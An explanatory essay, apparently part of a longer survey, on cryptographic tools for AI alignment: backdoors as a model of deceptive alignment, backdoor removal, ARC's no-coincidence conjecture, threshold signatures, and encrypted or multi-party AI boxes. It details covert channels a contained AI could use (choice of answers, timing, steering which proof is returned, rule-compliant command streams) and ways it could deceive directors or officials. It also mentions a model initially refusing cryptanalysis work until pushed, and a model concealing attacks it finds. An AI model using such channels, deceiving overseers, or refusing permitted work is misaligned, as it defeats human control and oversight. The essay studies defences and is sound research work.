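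Christiano and colleagues connect this question to alignment by using backdoors as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well when it detects signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. Here *f* is a fully cooperative model, *f*\* is the deceptive one and *x*\* is an input on which *f*\* misbehaves. A defence based on learning is unsatisfying here because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. A mechanistic defence might instead detect the part of the model that determines whether it is in training.

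But the comparison is imperfect. The defender has an advantage in the game because the trigger is chosen at random, and no similar restriction applies to a model that becomes deceptive through ordinary training. On the other hand, ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in the impossibility proof, and a real developer, unlike the defender in the game, can watch the whole training process.

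### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another kind of defence removes any backdoor without trying to detect it. Zamir compared it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a defence is possible for some tasks, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

They use *random self-reduction*, a technique from the 1980s that answers one question by asking several random ones. Suppose a supplier sells a model that should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after dividing by 101. The model is right on 96 of the 101 possible inputs, but the supplier has corrupted the other five, including 40. The buyer wants the answer for 40 and proceeds as follows:

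1. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 15, and asks the model about 15 and about 40 − 15 = 25.
2. The model answers 4 and 74.
3. She adds these and gets 78, which is correct, because 7 × 40 = 280 and 280 leaves a remainder of 78.

Each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers (she adds 101 if the subtraction goes below zero). So the chance that either is corrupt is at most about 10%, whichever inputs the supplier chose to corrupt. If she repeats this 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is about 3 in 10,000, though she never learns whether 40 was corrupt.

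This simple split doesn't work for a linear function of ordinary real numbers. Suppose a model estimates the fair price of a job from 100 measurements, each within some range. If the buyer subtracts a random input from *x*\*, the result may fall outside the range the model was built for. The distribution of the result also depends on *x*\*, so a supplier who is targeting a particular *x*\* could corrupt the model's outputs on the inputs the buyer is likely to try.

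In Goldwasser and colleagues' method, the buyer instead picks two random inputs on a straight line through *x*\* and uses the model's prices for them to estimate the price at *x*\*. If the model gives $340 at a distance of 2 from *x*\* and $460 at a distance of 3, the price rises by $120 per unit of distance, so the price at *x*\* should be $100. The buyer repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the estimates.

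Choosing the two inputs takes some care. If the permitted inputs form a 100-dimensional ball with *x*\* at its centre, the points within half the radius make up only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume. A supplier could corrupt all of them without any measurable loss of accuracy, yet a point chosen evenly along a line from the centre to the edge would land among them half the time. The method therefore favours distant points, in such a way that each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. (A common defence against small malicious changes to an input is to average the model's answers on inputs close to *x*\*. It fails against backdoors because the supplier can corrupt the whole neighbourhood.)

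The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of measurements, and the buyer needs no correctly labelled examples. To learn the function herself, she would need at least about as many examples as there are measurements. But this method magnifies small errors in the model. With 100 measurements, if the model is accurate to within a cent on most inputs, the theorem guarantees the cleaned prices only to within $20. A second method reduces this magnification and prevents the supplier from biasing the average answer, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that any errors in their labels are accidental.

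### Which tasks can people clean this way?

The buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier, because she can measure the model's overall accuracy on a modest sample and the theorem covers everything else the supplier might have done. But she must assume that the right answers are close to a linear function or to a polynomial of known degree, and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. For polynomials, the possible error grows very quickly with the degree, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

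They also give a method for certain yes-or-no tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve. It produces a complete clean model instead of cleaning one answer at a time. For some of these tasks, the method is much faster than any known way to learn the function from random examples.

No method can do this for every task. If the right answer for one input gives no clue to the right answer for any other, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Deciding whether an invoice is fraudulent falls between the two extremes. Honest invoices follow patterns, but nobody knows how to split one invoice into two random invoices whose answers add up to the answer for the first. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and one of their main suggestions for future work is to look for suitable structure in real data.

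Their definition of security would limit the method's use for alignment even if somebody found that structure. It requires the cleaned answers to essentially match those of a "canonical" model that the buyer would be happy to use, such as one she had trained honestly herself. But honest training can produce a model that relies on spelling mistakes to spot fraud, or one that behaves well only in tests. Cleaning removes what a dishonest supplier added, but it isn't designed to correct faults that honest training can also produce.

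### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his colleagues did their work on backdoors, is looking for a certificate weaker than a proof. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose *no-coincidence principle* is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason.

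Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. Let P(*C*) be the claim that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that receives *C* and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

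- For every *C* for which P(*C*) is true, there is advice π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit would satisfy P(*C*) only by an extraordinary coincidence. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand of them should do so, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits, however, have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, which could be written down briefly and checked by a computer.

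The verifier V is complete in the worst case but sound only on average, so given the right advice it must accept every circuit that has the property, but it may also accept some that don't. Suppose a circuit *C* leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Knowing this raises the estimated chance of P(*C*) from almost nothing to about 37%, so P(*C*) would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. V has to accept such circuits when they have the property, and it will probably accept similar ones that don't.

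This weakness is deliberate. "No invoice makes this model pay the fraudster" is also a claim that no input has a certain effect. If every true claim of this kind had a short proof that a computer could check, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. According to the Alignment Research Center, changing 99% to 100% would make its conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. The center expects that nobody will prove the conjecture from the usual axioms of mathematics, even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance, though people might still find a verifier that seems to work.

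An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC dropped it partly because a verifier could try a few random inputs and accept if they all gave 1. ARC wants an explanation of the model's internal structure that is good enough to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it fail. People wouldn't have to understand the explanation as long as a computer could use it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence that such explanations exist and change direction.

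### Progress since 2025

In March 2025 a forum post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, showed that with one extra assumption the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. Later that year, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, brought it closer to AI by replacing random circuits with random neural networks. A coincidence is only surprising if a network's outputs are usually almost independent of each other. They proved that the outputs of very wide random networks are nearly independent exactly when the *activation function*, the nonlinear step applied at each artificial neuron, averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Some popular activation functions don't meet this condition, but subtracting a constant from them fixes that.

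The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved towards estimating what a network does on average. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes a *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that, for any network design, some method of analysing the weights can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as testing it on random inputs, when the results are averaged over random networks of that design.

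The estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose somebody wants to know what share of the numbers up to a billion have an even number of prime factors, and 60 of the first 100 she tries do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 60%. An estimator of ARC's kind would start from a reason to expect 50% and adjust only for the 100 numbers it had checked, so its estimate would stay very close to 50%. If the true share were far from 50%, there should be a reason, and somebody could supply it as advice. Under the same rule, good behavior on every test would not be enough to give a model a good estimate.

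ARC has a method of this kind that beats sampling for simple random networks. But trained networks aren't random, and ARC acknowledges that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to improve an estimate. They also haven't precisely defined another goal, detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons.

Obfuscation is a problem for this plan too, because somebody could in principle scramble a model's weights before anyone analysed them. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. An auditor who receives only the finished weights would need the developer to give her this record, and a proof of training could show that it was genuine.

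## Can cryptography limit what an AI can do, whatever it wants?

An auditor who can't certify what a model will do may still be able to limit what it can do. The theorem about signatures applies to every efficient adversary, whatever its motives, and that includes any AI agent running on a real computer. The agent's chance of forging a signature is negligible even if it has learned the wrong objective, contains a backdoor, or behaves well only when it recognises a test.

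The strongest argument for using cryptography in alignment is that nobody has to find out what the AI wants. But a security theorem rules out only the event named in its definition. The restriction also applies when the AI has good motives, so an agent with a good reason to pay an urgent bill can't forge a signature to do it.

### Two signatures out of three

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent prepare payments but requires two of its three directors, Anna, Ben and Carla, to sign before any money moves. The bank could hold three verification keys and require two valid signatures. A *threshold signature* enforces the same rule with one signing key that none of the directors has.

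Adi Shamir published the method for splitting the key in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. A dealer picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line 42 + 17*x*. Anna receives the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 59, Ben the value at 2, which is 76, and Carla the value at 3, which is 93. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point alone gives no information about the key, because for each of the 101 possible keys there is exactly one line through that point.

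The directors can sign without putting the key together. In some schemes the signature on an order is *h*ᵏ, where *h* is a number computed from the order and *k* is the key. Anna sends the bank *h*⁵⁹ and Ben sends *h*⁷⁶. The bank squares Anna's number and divides by Ben's. Since 2 × 59 − 76 = 42, the result is *h*⁴², the signature the whole key would have produced. Real schemes use numbers with dozens of digits.

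The security game gives the adversary more power than Eve had. The adversary may hold one director's share, choose the orders the others are asked to sign, and see every resulting signature. She wins if she produces a valid signature on an order that no other director agreed to. In a secure scheme, every efficient adversary has a negligible chance of winning, so the agent can't move money alone even if it has stolen Anna's share.

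The agent could still trick the directors into signing. Suppose a well-written false request fools each director one time in ten. If they judge independently, it fools at least two of the three about 2.8% of the time, and an agent that sends 100 such requests has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred attempts to forge the signatures would still fail. The directors probably don't judge independently, since Ben may sign because Anna already has. And if the agent controls what appears on their screens, it can show them one order while their devices sign another.

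An agent that obtains two shares has the key, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover harm that needs no signature. The agent reads the company's mail, so it could send customers' details to a competitor. It could also delay a small supplier's bills until the supplier went bankrupt. The company would need a separate lock for each of these actions.

### Computing on encrypted data

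In 2010 Paul Christiano suggested closing every channel at once and then opening a single narrow one. His proposal relies on *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer perform any calculation on encrypted data without the key. The result is also encrypted, so only the key holder can read it. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) presents it as a way to let somebody process your data without giving them access to it.

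A simplified version uses whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small even number, called noise, and then a large random multiple of 1,001. She might encrypt 1 as 1 + 6 + 25,025 = 25,032 and 0 as 0 + 10 + 40,040 = 40,050. To decrypt, she divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. Here the remainders are 7 and 10.

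Someone without the key can add the two encrypted numbers and get 65,082. Its remainder is 17, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. Multiplying the two encrypted numbers gives 1,002,531,600, whose remainder is 70, so it decrypts to 0. The decrypted sum is 1 only when exactly one of the original bits is 1, and the decrypted product is 1 only when both are. With these two operations and some constants, a computer can carry out any calculation on bits.

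The remainders grow as the computer calculates, which can make the answer wrong. If the computer multiplies its two results, the answer should be 0, because one of them stands for 0. But 70 × 17 = 1,190, which is more than 1,001, so the remainder becomes 1,190 − 1,001 = 189. Because 189 is odd, the owner reads a 1.

Gentry's solution is called *bootstrapping*. Decryption removes noise, but the computer mustn't have the key, so the owner gives it an encrypted copy. The computer uses this copy to carry out decryption as a homomorphic calculation. The output is a new encryption of the same bit, with only the noise that this fixed calculation adds. The computer can repeat this whenever the noise gets too high, so it can go on calculating indefinitely.

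### An AI in an encrypted box

Christiano's idea was to encrypt the AI itself, along with everything it reads and writes:

1. People encrypt the AI's code and a description of the task, and keep the key well away from the computer that will run it.
2. The computer runs a public interpreter on the encrypted code for a fixed time. The interpreter goes through the same operations whatever program it has been given.
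3. A checking program, also running under encryption, tests what the AI has written. Its verdict is one encrypted bit.
4. The key holders decrypt that bit. If it is a no, they learn nothing else. In the original proposal the AI's task was to design a safe successor, so after a yes the computer would run the successor, still encrypted, and the key holders would decrypt only the successor's message.

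The argument that this contains the AI is a reduction. If the AI could make the computer do something that an efficient observer would notice, the observer could tell an encrypted copy of the AI from an encrypted copy of a harmless program of the same size, which would break the encryption. As with signatures, the argument doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

Whoever holds the key has a great deal of power, so splitting the key would help. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes dividing it among *n* custodians, at least *m* of whom must cooperate to send text to the AI or read its replies. If they see bad behaviour, they destroy their pieces. With five custodians and a threshold of three, any three can use the AI, and any three can shut it off for good by destroying their pieces.

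### What should the test be?

The checking program has to decide whether the successor is safe, so someone has to define "safe" in a form a computer can evaluate. Christiano accepted that this would probably be incredibly difficult, though he thought it would be easier than designing a safe AI. The encryption prevents anything from leaving the box before the checker approves it, but it doesn't make the checker more accurate. Villa and colleagues' condition for a good result, φ, is no easier to compute inside the box than outside it.

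The key holders could settle for a test that people know how to write, such as requiring a high score on sample invoices. But the post *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* concedes that a deceptive model might pass the tests and be released from the box. It suggests combining the box with the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, but that approach requires a safety specification and a world model, and nobody knows how to write either for a general-purpose AI.

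Encryption may even make testing harder. Hedderich, discussing a similar proposal, points out that an encrypted AI's inner workings could be more difficult to interpret. Researchers looking for a hidden objective would have to specify their whole investigation in advance and run it without seeing the intermediate results.

The box is more useful where people can write a sound checker. For example, a program can check a formal proof of a theorem and release it only if it is valid. But a valid proof can also contain a message. If there are a million equally good ways to write the proof, the AI can convey about 20 bits by choosing among them, and the checker will accept any of them.

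### How much can one answer carry?

The number of answers an AI can choose from limits how much information it can send. An answer chosen from *M* possibilities carries at most log₂ *M* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. A payment of a whole number of dollars up to 1,000, to one of 50 suppliers, carries less than 16 bits. A reply of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries up to 1,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 16,600 bits. People can consider both answers to a yes-or-no question before they ask it, but they can't consider all of the roughly 2^16,600 possible replies of 1,000 tokens, some of which may be extremely persuasive.

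The timing of an answer can also convey information. If the AI could choose the second at which its answer appeared during a ten-minute period, that choice alone would carry more than nine bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a follow-up to his proposal, Christiano therefore has the filter report after exactly ten minutes, whatever happens inside it.

He also describes a way to get a long answer when each question returns only one bit. People first ask whether the AI can give the checker a proof that is one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the answer is yes. They then ask whether there is a proof of that length that starts with 0, and work out the rest one bit at a time in the same way. A proof of 1,000 bits takes about 2,000 questions, or two weeks at ten minutes each. If the AI supplies a proof whenever it can, people get the shortest proof, or the first in alphabetical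 order if several are equally short. The AI then has no choice about which proof they get, so it cannot hide a message in it.

The AI can't fake a yes, because only a real proof produces one. But by choosing when to withhold a proof it has found, it can steer people towards a longer proof that it prefers. Christiano hoped to prevent this by rewarding or punishing a fresh copy of the AI after each question. Readers objected that the copies might cooperate, and he later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Without a working safeguard, we have to assume that 2,000 yes-or-no answers could let the AI send up to 2,000 bits of information.

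A narrow opening also limits only how many messages the AI can choose between. A single bit is enough to answer "Is this drug safe?" or "Should we send the $30,000?", and it can do a lot of harm if people act on it. The box keeps the AI from manipulating the people outside with clever wording, but they still need a way to check an answer before relying on it.

### What encryption costs

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* argues that nobody will build such a box. It estimates that homomorphic encryption takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing. Multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers, for example, takes about nine seconds. Even if the overhead fell to ten times, a company would have to spend ten times its ordinary computing budget on containment. The paper predicts that AI companies would refuse to pay, because investors fund powerful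 AI in order to deploy it and a box restricts deployment. It also argues that whoever controlled the key to a working box could become dangerously powerful.

The post supports its estimate with a formula in which the amount of computing needed grows as λ⁴ × 2ᴸ, where λ measures the level of security and *L* is the *depth* of the calculation, the number of steps that have to be done one after another. Each extra step would therefore double the computing needed. Something like this happens in the simplified scheme above if nobody removes the noise, because each round of multiplication roughly doubles the number of digits in the remainder, so the key has to be twice as long. But bootstrapping resets the noise, so the computing needed per operation stays roughly constant however deep the calculation is, and the total grows with the number of operations.

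Recent measurements support this. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, on encrypted text. With one method, a single layer took 10.6 seconds on an H100 GPU. If each layer added just one step to the depth, the formula would make 32 layers take about two billion times as long as one, or some 700 years. With another method, the whole model took 94.5 seconds on the same kind of GPU.

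That was for reading a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens. The same task took 85.3 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a newer GPU with more memory, and 21.6 seconds on eight of them. Writing a reply is slower. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each token that the same model writes, so a reply of 1,000 tokens could take more than a day.

Without encryption, one of these GPUs can read the model's weights from memory in about a hundredth of a second, and processing a short prompt shouldn't take much longer. Encryption therefore probably makes the computation several thousand times slower, which is towards the lower end of the post's range. The nine-second multiplication is a poor guide to current systems. The scheme by You and colleagues packs tens of thousands of approximate numbers into one encrypted message, and bootstrapping the whole message takes about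 19 milliseconds on an H100.

The post also doubts that better hardware could help much, but better software has made encrypted computation much faster. In 2025 a system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT on encrypted text with one A100 GPU. You and colleagues cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, using THOR's method.

A box would take more computation than these figures suggest, because both systems were designed to protect a customer's text and leave the model's weights unencrypted on the server. Anyone who broke into that server could copy the weights and run the AI outside the box. Encrypting the weights as well would require multiplying encrypted numbers by each other instead of by ordinary numbers, which is more work. Encrypting the training, as the post imagines, would be much less practical still. At 85.3 seconds for 128 tokens, a single pass over a trillion tokens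 of text would take one GPU about 21,000 years, not counting the backward pass. The post's formula is wrong, but its conclusion still holds for today's frontier models.

### Splitting the computation between three parties

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate something together without any of them seeing the data. Two groups of researchers, one including Goldwasser, discovered general methods for this in the 1980s.

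Anna, Ben and Carla can add two secret numbers using the same kind of line that split the signing key. Their shares of the number 42 were 59, 76 and 93. Suppose they also hold shares of the number 10, which are 15, 20 and 25, from the line 10 + 5*x*. Each of them adds their own two shares, without sending a message or learning either secret. Anna gets 74 and Ben gets 96, and 2 × 74 − 96 = 52, the correct sum.

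Multiplication takes more work. If each party multiplies its two shares and keeps only the remainder, the results are 77, 5 and 2. These points lie on a parabola instead of a line, so it takes all three to find the product: 3 × 77 − 3 × 5 + 2 = 218, which leaves the same remainder, 16, as 42 × 10 = 420. Another multiplication would give a curve that three points can't determine, so the parties first exchange messages that turn the parabola back into a line with the same starting value. They hide that value with a random number that none of them knows, so the messages don't reveal it.

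Any program can be built from addition and multiplication, so the three of them can run an AI this way. As before, the AI is contained because if it could make Anna's computer do anything unusual, Anna would learn something about the AI from her shares, which is impossible. This holds even if she has unlimited computing power, so the scheme needs no hardness assumption.

It can also be much faster. The post includes a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, which ran only three times slower than normal. But all three parties were on one computer. The post recommends placing their machines at least a kilometre apart, to prevent hidden signals between them, and each layer of multiplications then has to wait for a message to arrive. At the speed of light a kilometre takes 3.3 microseconds, so a million layers would add 3.3 seconds. If the parties were on opposite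 sides of the world, the same million layers would add about 12 hours. (*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* estimates that multi-party computation would make a box at least 100 times slower still, but it has in mind using it on top of homomorphic encryption.)

Measurements of the overhead for language models are harder to find. *FESC* (2026) cites a paper on a system called PUMA. That paper's title claims secure inference with LLaMA-7B in five minutes, but doesn't specify how much text that covers. According to Schneier on Security's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), multi-party computation could still handle only applications of limited size and complexity. The paper that post describes suggests giving the private data to a capable AI model instead, but this doesn't help someone who is building a box because they don't trust the model.

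The scheme relies on an assumption about people rather than a hardness assumption. Anna, Ben and Carla must all follow the protocol, and no two of them may pool their shares. Any two who did could reconstruct the AI and run it wherever they like. A version with five parties can withstand two of them pooling what they know, but three could still reconstruct the AI. No theorem covers the choice of parties, who might be rival governments with good reason to watch one another, or companies that a single government could force to cooperate. The test for releasing an answer is also as hard to write as it was for an encrypted box.

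### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cryptography around the machines an AI controls and leaves the AI itself unencrypted. Its main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on its own computer and has no direct connection to the steering, motor or brakes. It sends each command to a *rule enforcement module*, a small program on a separate controller, which checks the command against a set of written rules. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a safe alternative, does nothing, or prompts the AI to try again. For example, a rule might set a maximum steering angle for each speed, and the module would reduce any larger angle to that maximum.

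The engineers who build the module don't write the rules. For a car, transport specialists would draft them and a public body, such as a traffic agency, would approve them. The rules must be written in a restricted language that excludes recursion and anything probabilistic or vague, so that people can test the module exhaustively or prove that it works as intended. The public body then signs the rules on an offline computer, with a key that never leaves a chip in a USB stick. For greater security, the system can require signatures from *M* out of *N* people. The controller loads only rules and software with valid signatures, and trusted hardware checks that nobody has altered them.

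Wang and colleagues claim that this is provably safe even if the AI is determined to cause a catastrophe and knows every detail of the design. They rely on three assumptions besides the cryptographic ones:

- The AI and the system it controls are on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks, and never through physical access to the hardware.
- People can write rules that would prevent disaster if they were fully enforced.

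The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. In the formal proof, this assumption is that there is a rule set with which the module can correct any command, in any situation, into an acceptable one. The rest of the proof shows that the rules and module that load are the ones people signed. Together these imply that the car receives only acceptable commands. Wang and colleagues describe the completeness of the rules as outside the scope of their paper. They add that people can update the rules, so the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks.

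Writing such rules is hard even for a car. Ignoring a command is safe when the car is parked but may be dangerous on a motorway, so the rules need a safe alternative for every situation the car could be in. The module must also rely on sensors to detect which situation the car is in.

The team tested the module by having GPT-4o-mini find routes on small maps. On its own, the model succeeded on 90% of 3 × 3 maps, 70% of 5 × 5 maps and 10% of 7 × 7 maps. When the module rejected any move off the road and made the model choose again, it succeeded every time. In separate tests, the controller refused to load altered software, and another program that tried to reach the controls directly was denied access. These results show that the parts work together, but the route-finding test doesn't show how the rules would hold up against an AI that was looking for gaps in them. In that test, the model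 made illegal moves only by mistake, and one short rule defined them all.

This design needs far less computation than an encrypted box, because the AI runs at full speed and only the module's checks are added. But it also lets the AI send out far more information. If a car accepts ten commands a second, each chosen from 100 permitted ones, the AI can send about 66 bits a second, or 16,600 bits in a little over four minutes. All of those commands obey the rules, just as each of the four $7,500 instalments did. If somebody notices such a gap in the rules, the public body can sign a new rule to close it. The AI can't forge that signature, but an AI that helps officials draft the rules could still persuade them to sign a bad one.

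## Would these guarantees hold against a very capable AI?

An AI that failed to persuade officials to sign a bad rule might try to forge their signature. Wang and colleagues argue that it couldn't, because cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level" as long as the keys stay secret and the hardness assumptions are true. They conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could only try every key in turn.

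If no feasible computation can solve the problem behind a signature scheme, even a very capable AI can't forge signatures. But a hardness assumption is a claim that no fast method exists, and a very capable AI might find one. It could then break the scheme without contradicting any theorem.

### Guarantees without a hardness assumption

Some guarantees are *information-theoretic*, meaning they hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, because what it sees doesn't contain the information it needs to break them. Others are *computational*, meaning the adversary has enough information to break them, but using it would take too long. For example, a public verification key usually determines the signing key, so an AI with unlimited time could work it out.

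| Guarantee | Against unlimited computing power | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One director's share reveals nothing about the split key | Holds | She sees only that share |
| Three parties run an AI without seeing it | Holds | All follow the protocol, and no two pool their shares |
| A live sum-check on data the verifier holds | Holds | The prover can't predict her random choices |
| Nobody can forge a signature | Fails | A mathematical problem is hard |
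| A proof of inference sent as a single file is sound | Fails | The hash function has no exploitable weakness |
| Homomorphic encryption hides an AI | Fails | Certain lattice problems are hard |

A system is only as strong as its weakest part, so splitting the signing key between Anna, Ben and Carla doesn't help against an AI that can calculate the whole key from the bank's verification key.

The bank could replace the signature with an information-theoretic check. Suppose Anna and the bank share two secret numbers, 17 and 42, and work with remainders after dividing by 101. To approve order number 5, Anna computes 17 × 5 + 42 = 127 and sends the remainder, 26, as a tag. An AI that sees this tag learns one point on a line but not its slope, so every tag for order 6 is still equally likely. Its chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 101, or about 1 in 10³⁸ if a prime near 2¹²⁸ replaces 101.

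But Anna and the bank need new secret numbers for every order, because two tags made with the same numbers would reveal the line. The bank could also forge Anna's approval, since it knows the same secrets. Signatures avoid both problems, but their security rests on the assumption that some computational problem is too hard for an attacker to solve.

### Searching for a 128-bit key

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Wang and colleagues imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a computer with 128 processor cores, and that each core tests three billion keys a second. Trying every key would take these computers about 3.5 billion years, and still 3.5 million years if they were a thousand times faster.

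Now suppose someone finds a method that halves the exponent, so the attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps. One of those computers could finish in about 18 months, and all of them together would need six thousandths of a second. To get the same improvement from hardware alone, the attacker would need computers about 18 billion billion times faster.

Attacks faster than exhaustive search already exist for much of public-key cryptography. An attacker who tried every possible factor of a 2,048-bit number might need 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. The best known factoring method needs far less work, so NIST rates a key of this length at only 112 bits of security, meaning that breaking it would take about 2¹¹² operations. In 1994 Peter Shor found a far faster method that would work on a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built.

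### What AI models found in 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that wasn't on general release. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review.

The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had known how to exploit. Using it reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The research took 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on this kind of cryptography.

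The other attack was on AES, the most widely used *symmetric cipher*, in which the sender and receiver share one key. AES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, ten in the version Anthropic studied. The model made the best known attack on a version shortened to seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, and finding this improvement also cost about $100,000. Even a factor of 800 takes less than ten off the exponent when the attack's running time is written as a power of two. The attacker would also have to get the key's owner to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ messages of the attacker's choice, so the attack remains impractical.

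Neither result affected any deployed system. Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, who assessed the results independently in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considered the HAWK attack very meaningful and the AES attack a modest improvement on work from 2013. He was particularly concerned that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its strength but remove most of its advantage over other schemes. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

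On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on some problems of this kind. For large enough problems, the attack is faster than earlier methods.

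An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20(log₂ *n*)², where the 20 is made up for illustration. At *n* = 65,536, the new exponent is only 5,120, compared with 65,536 for the old attack. But at *n* = 256 the new exponent is 1,280, so the old attack is much faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, estimated that the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest keys in the standards. The group expected the attack to improve, but didn't know whether it would ever threaten keys of practical size. A footnote mentions separate attacks that use ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture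 about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

Days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public but withheld the details, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. They also said that NIST's post-quantum standards weren't affected and urged people to move to them faster, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods.

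These discoveries are evidence against the claim that an intelligent adversary could only search for the key. The best known attack on HAWK improved in 60 hours, although the scheme and its hardware stayed the same. A computational guarantee is therefore strongest against attackers who know no better method than those cryptographers have found.

In these cases the companies reported what their models had found, but a model with harmful goals might not reveal an attack it found. A model's failure to find an attack doesn't prove much either. Claude at first refused to work seriously on AES because it considered progress impossible, and made progress only after a researcher pushed it to try. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

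### When a hash replaces the verifier

Provable inference usually replaces a live verifier's random choices with hashes of the prover's messages, a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. This *Fiat–Shamir transform* lets the prover test variations of a false claim in private. If each had a 1 in 50 million chance of passing, a prover who tested a million a second would need less than a minute, on average, to find one that passed. Sable therefore draws its random values from a much larger field.

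A more basic problem is that the security proof usually treats the hash function as random, but a real hash function is a public program. Cryptographers had known since around 2000 that this could make the transform unsafe, but their examples were protocols built to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed a failure in a standard proof system based on GKR, the layer-by-layer method behind some proofs of inference. For any program and any wrong output, they could write a second program that behaved identically to the first, then produce an accepted proof that it gave the wrong output.

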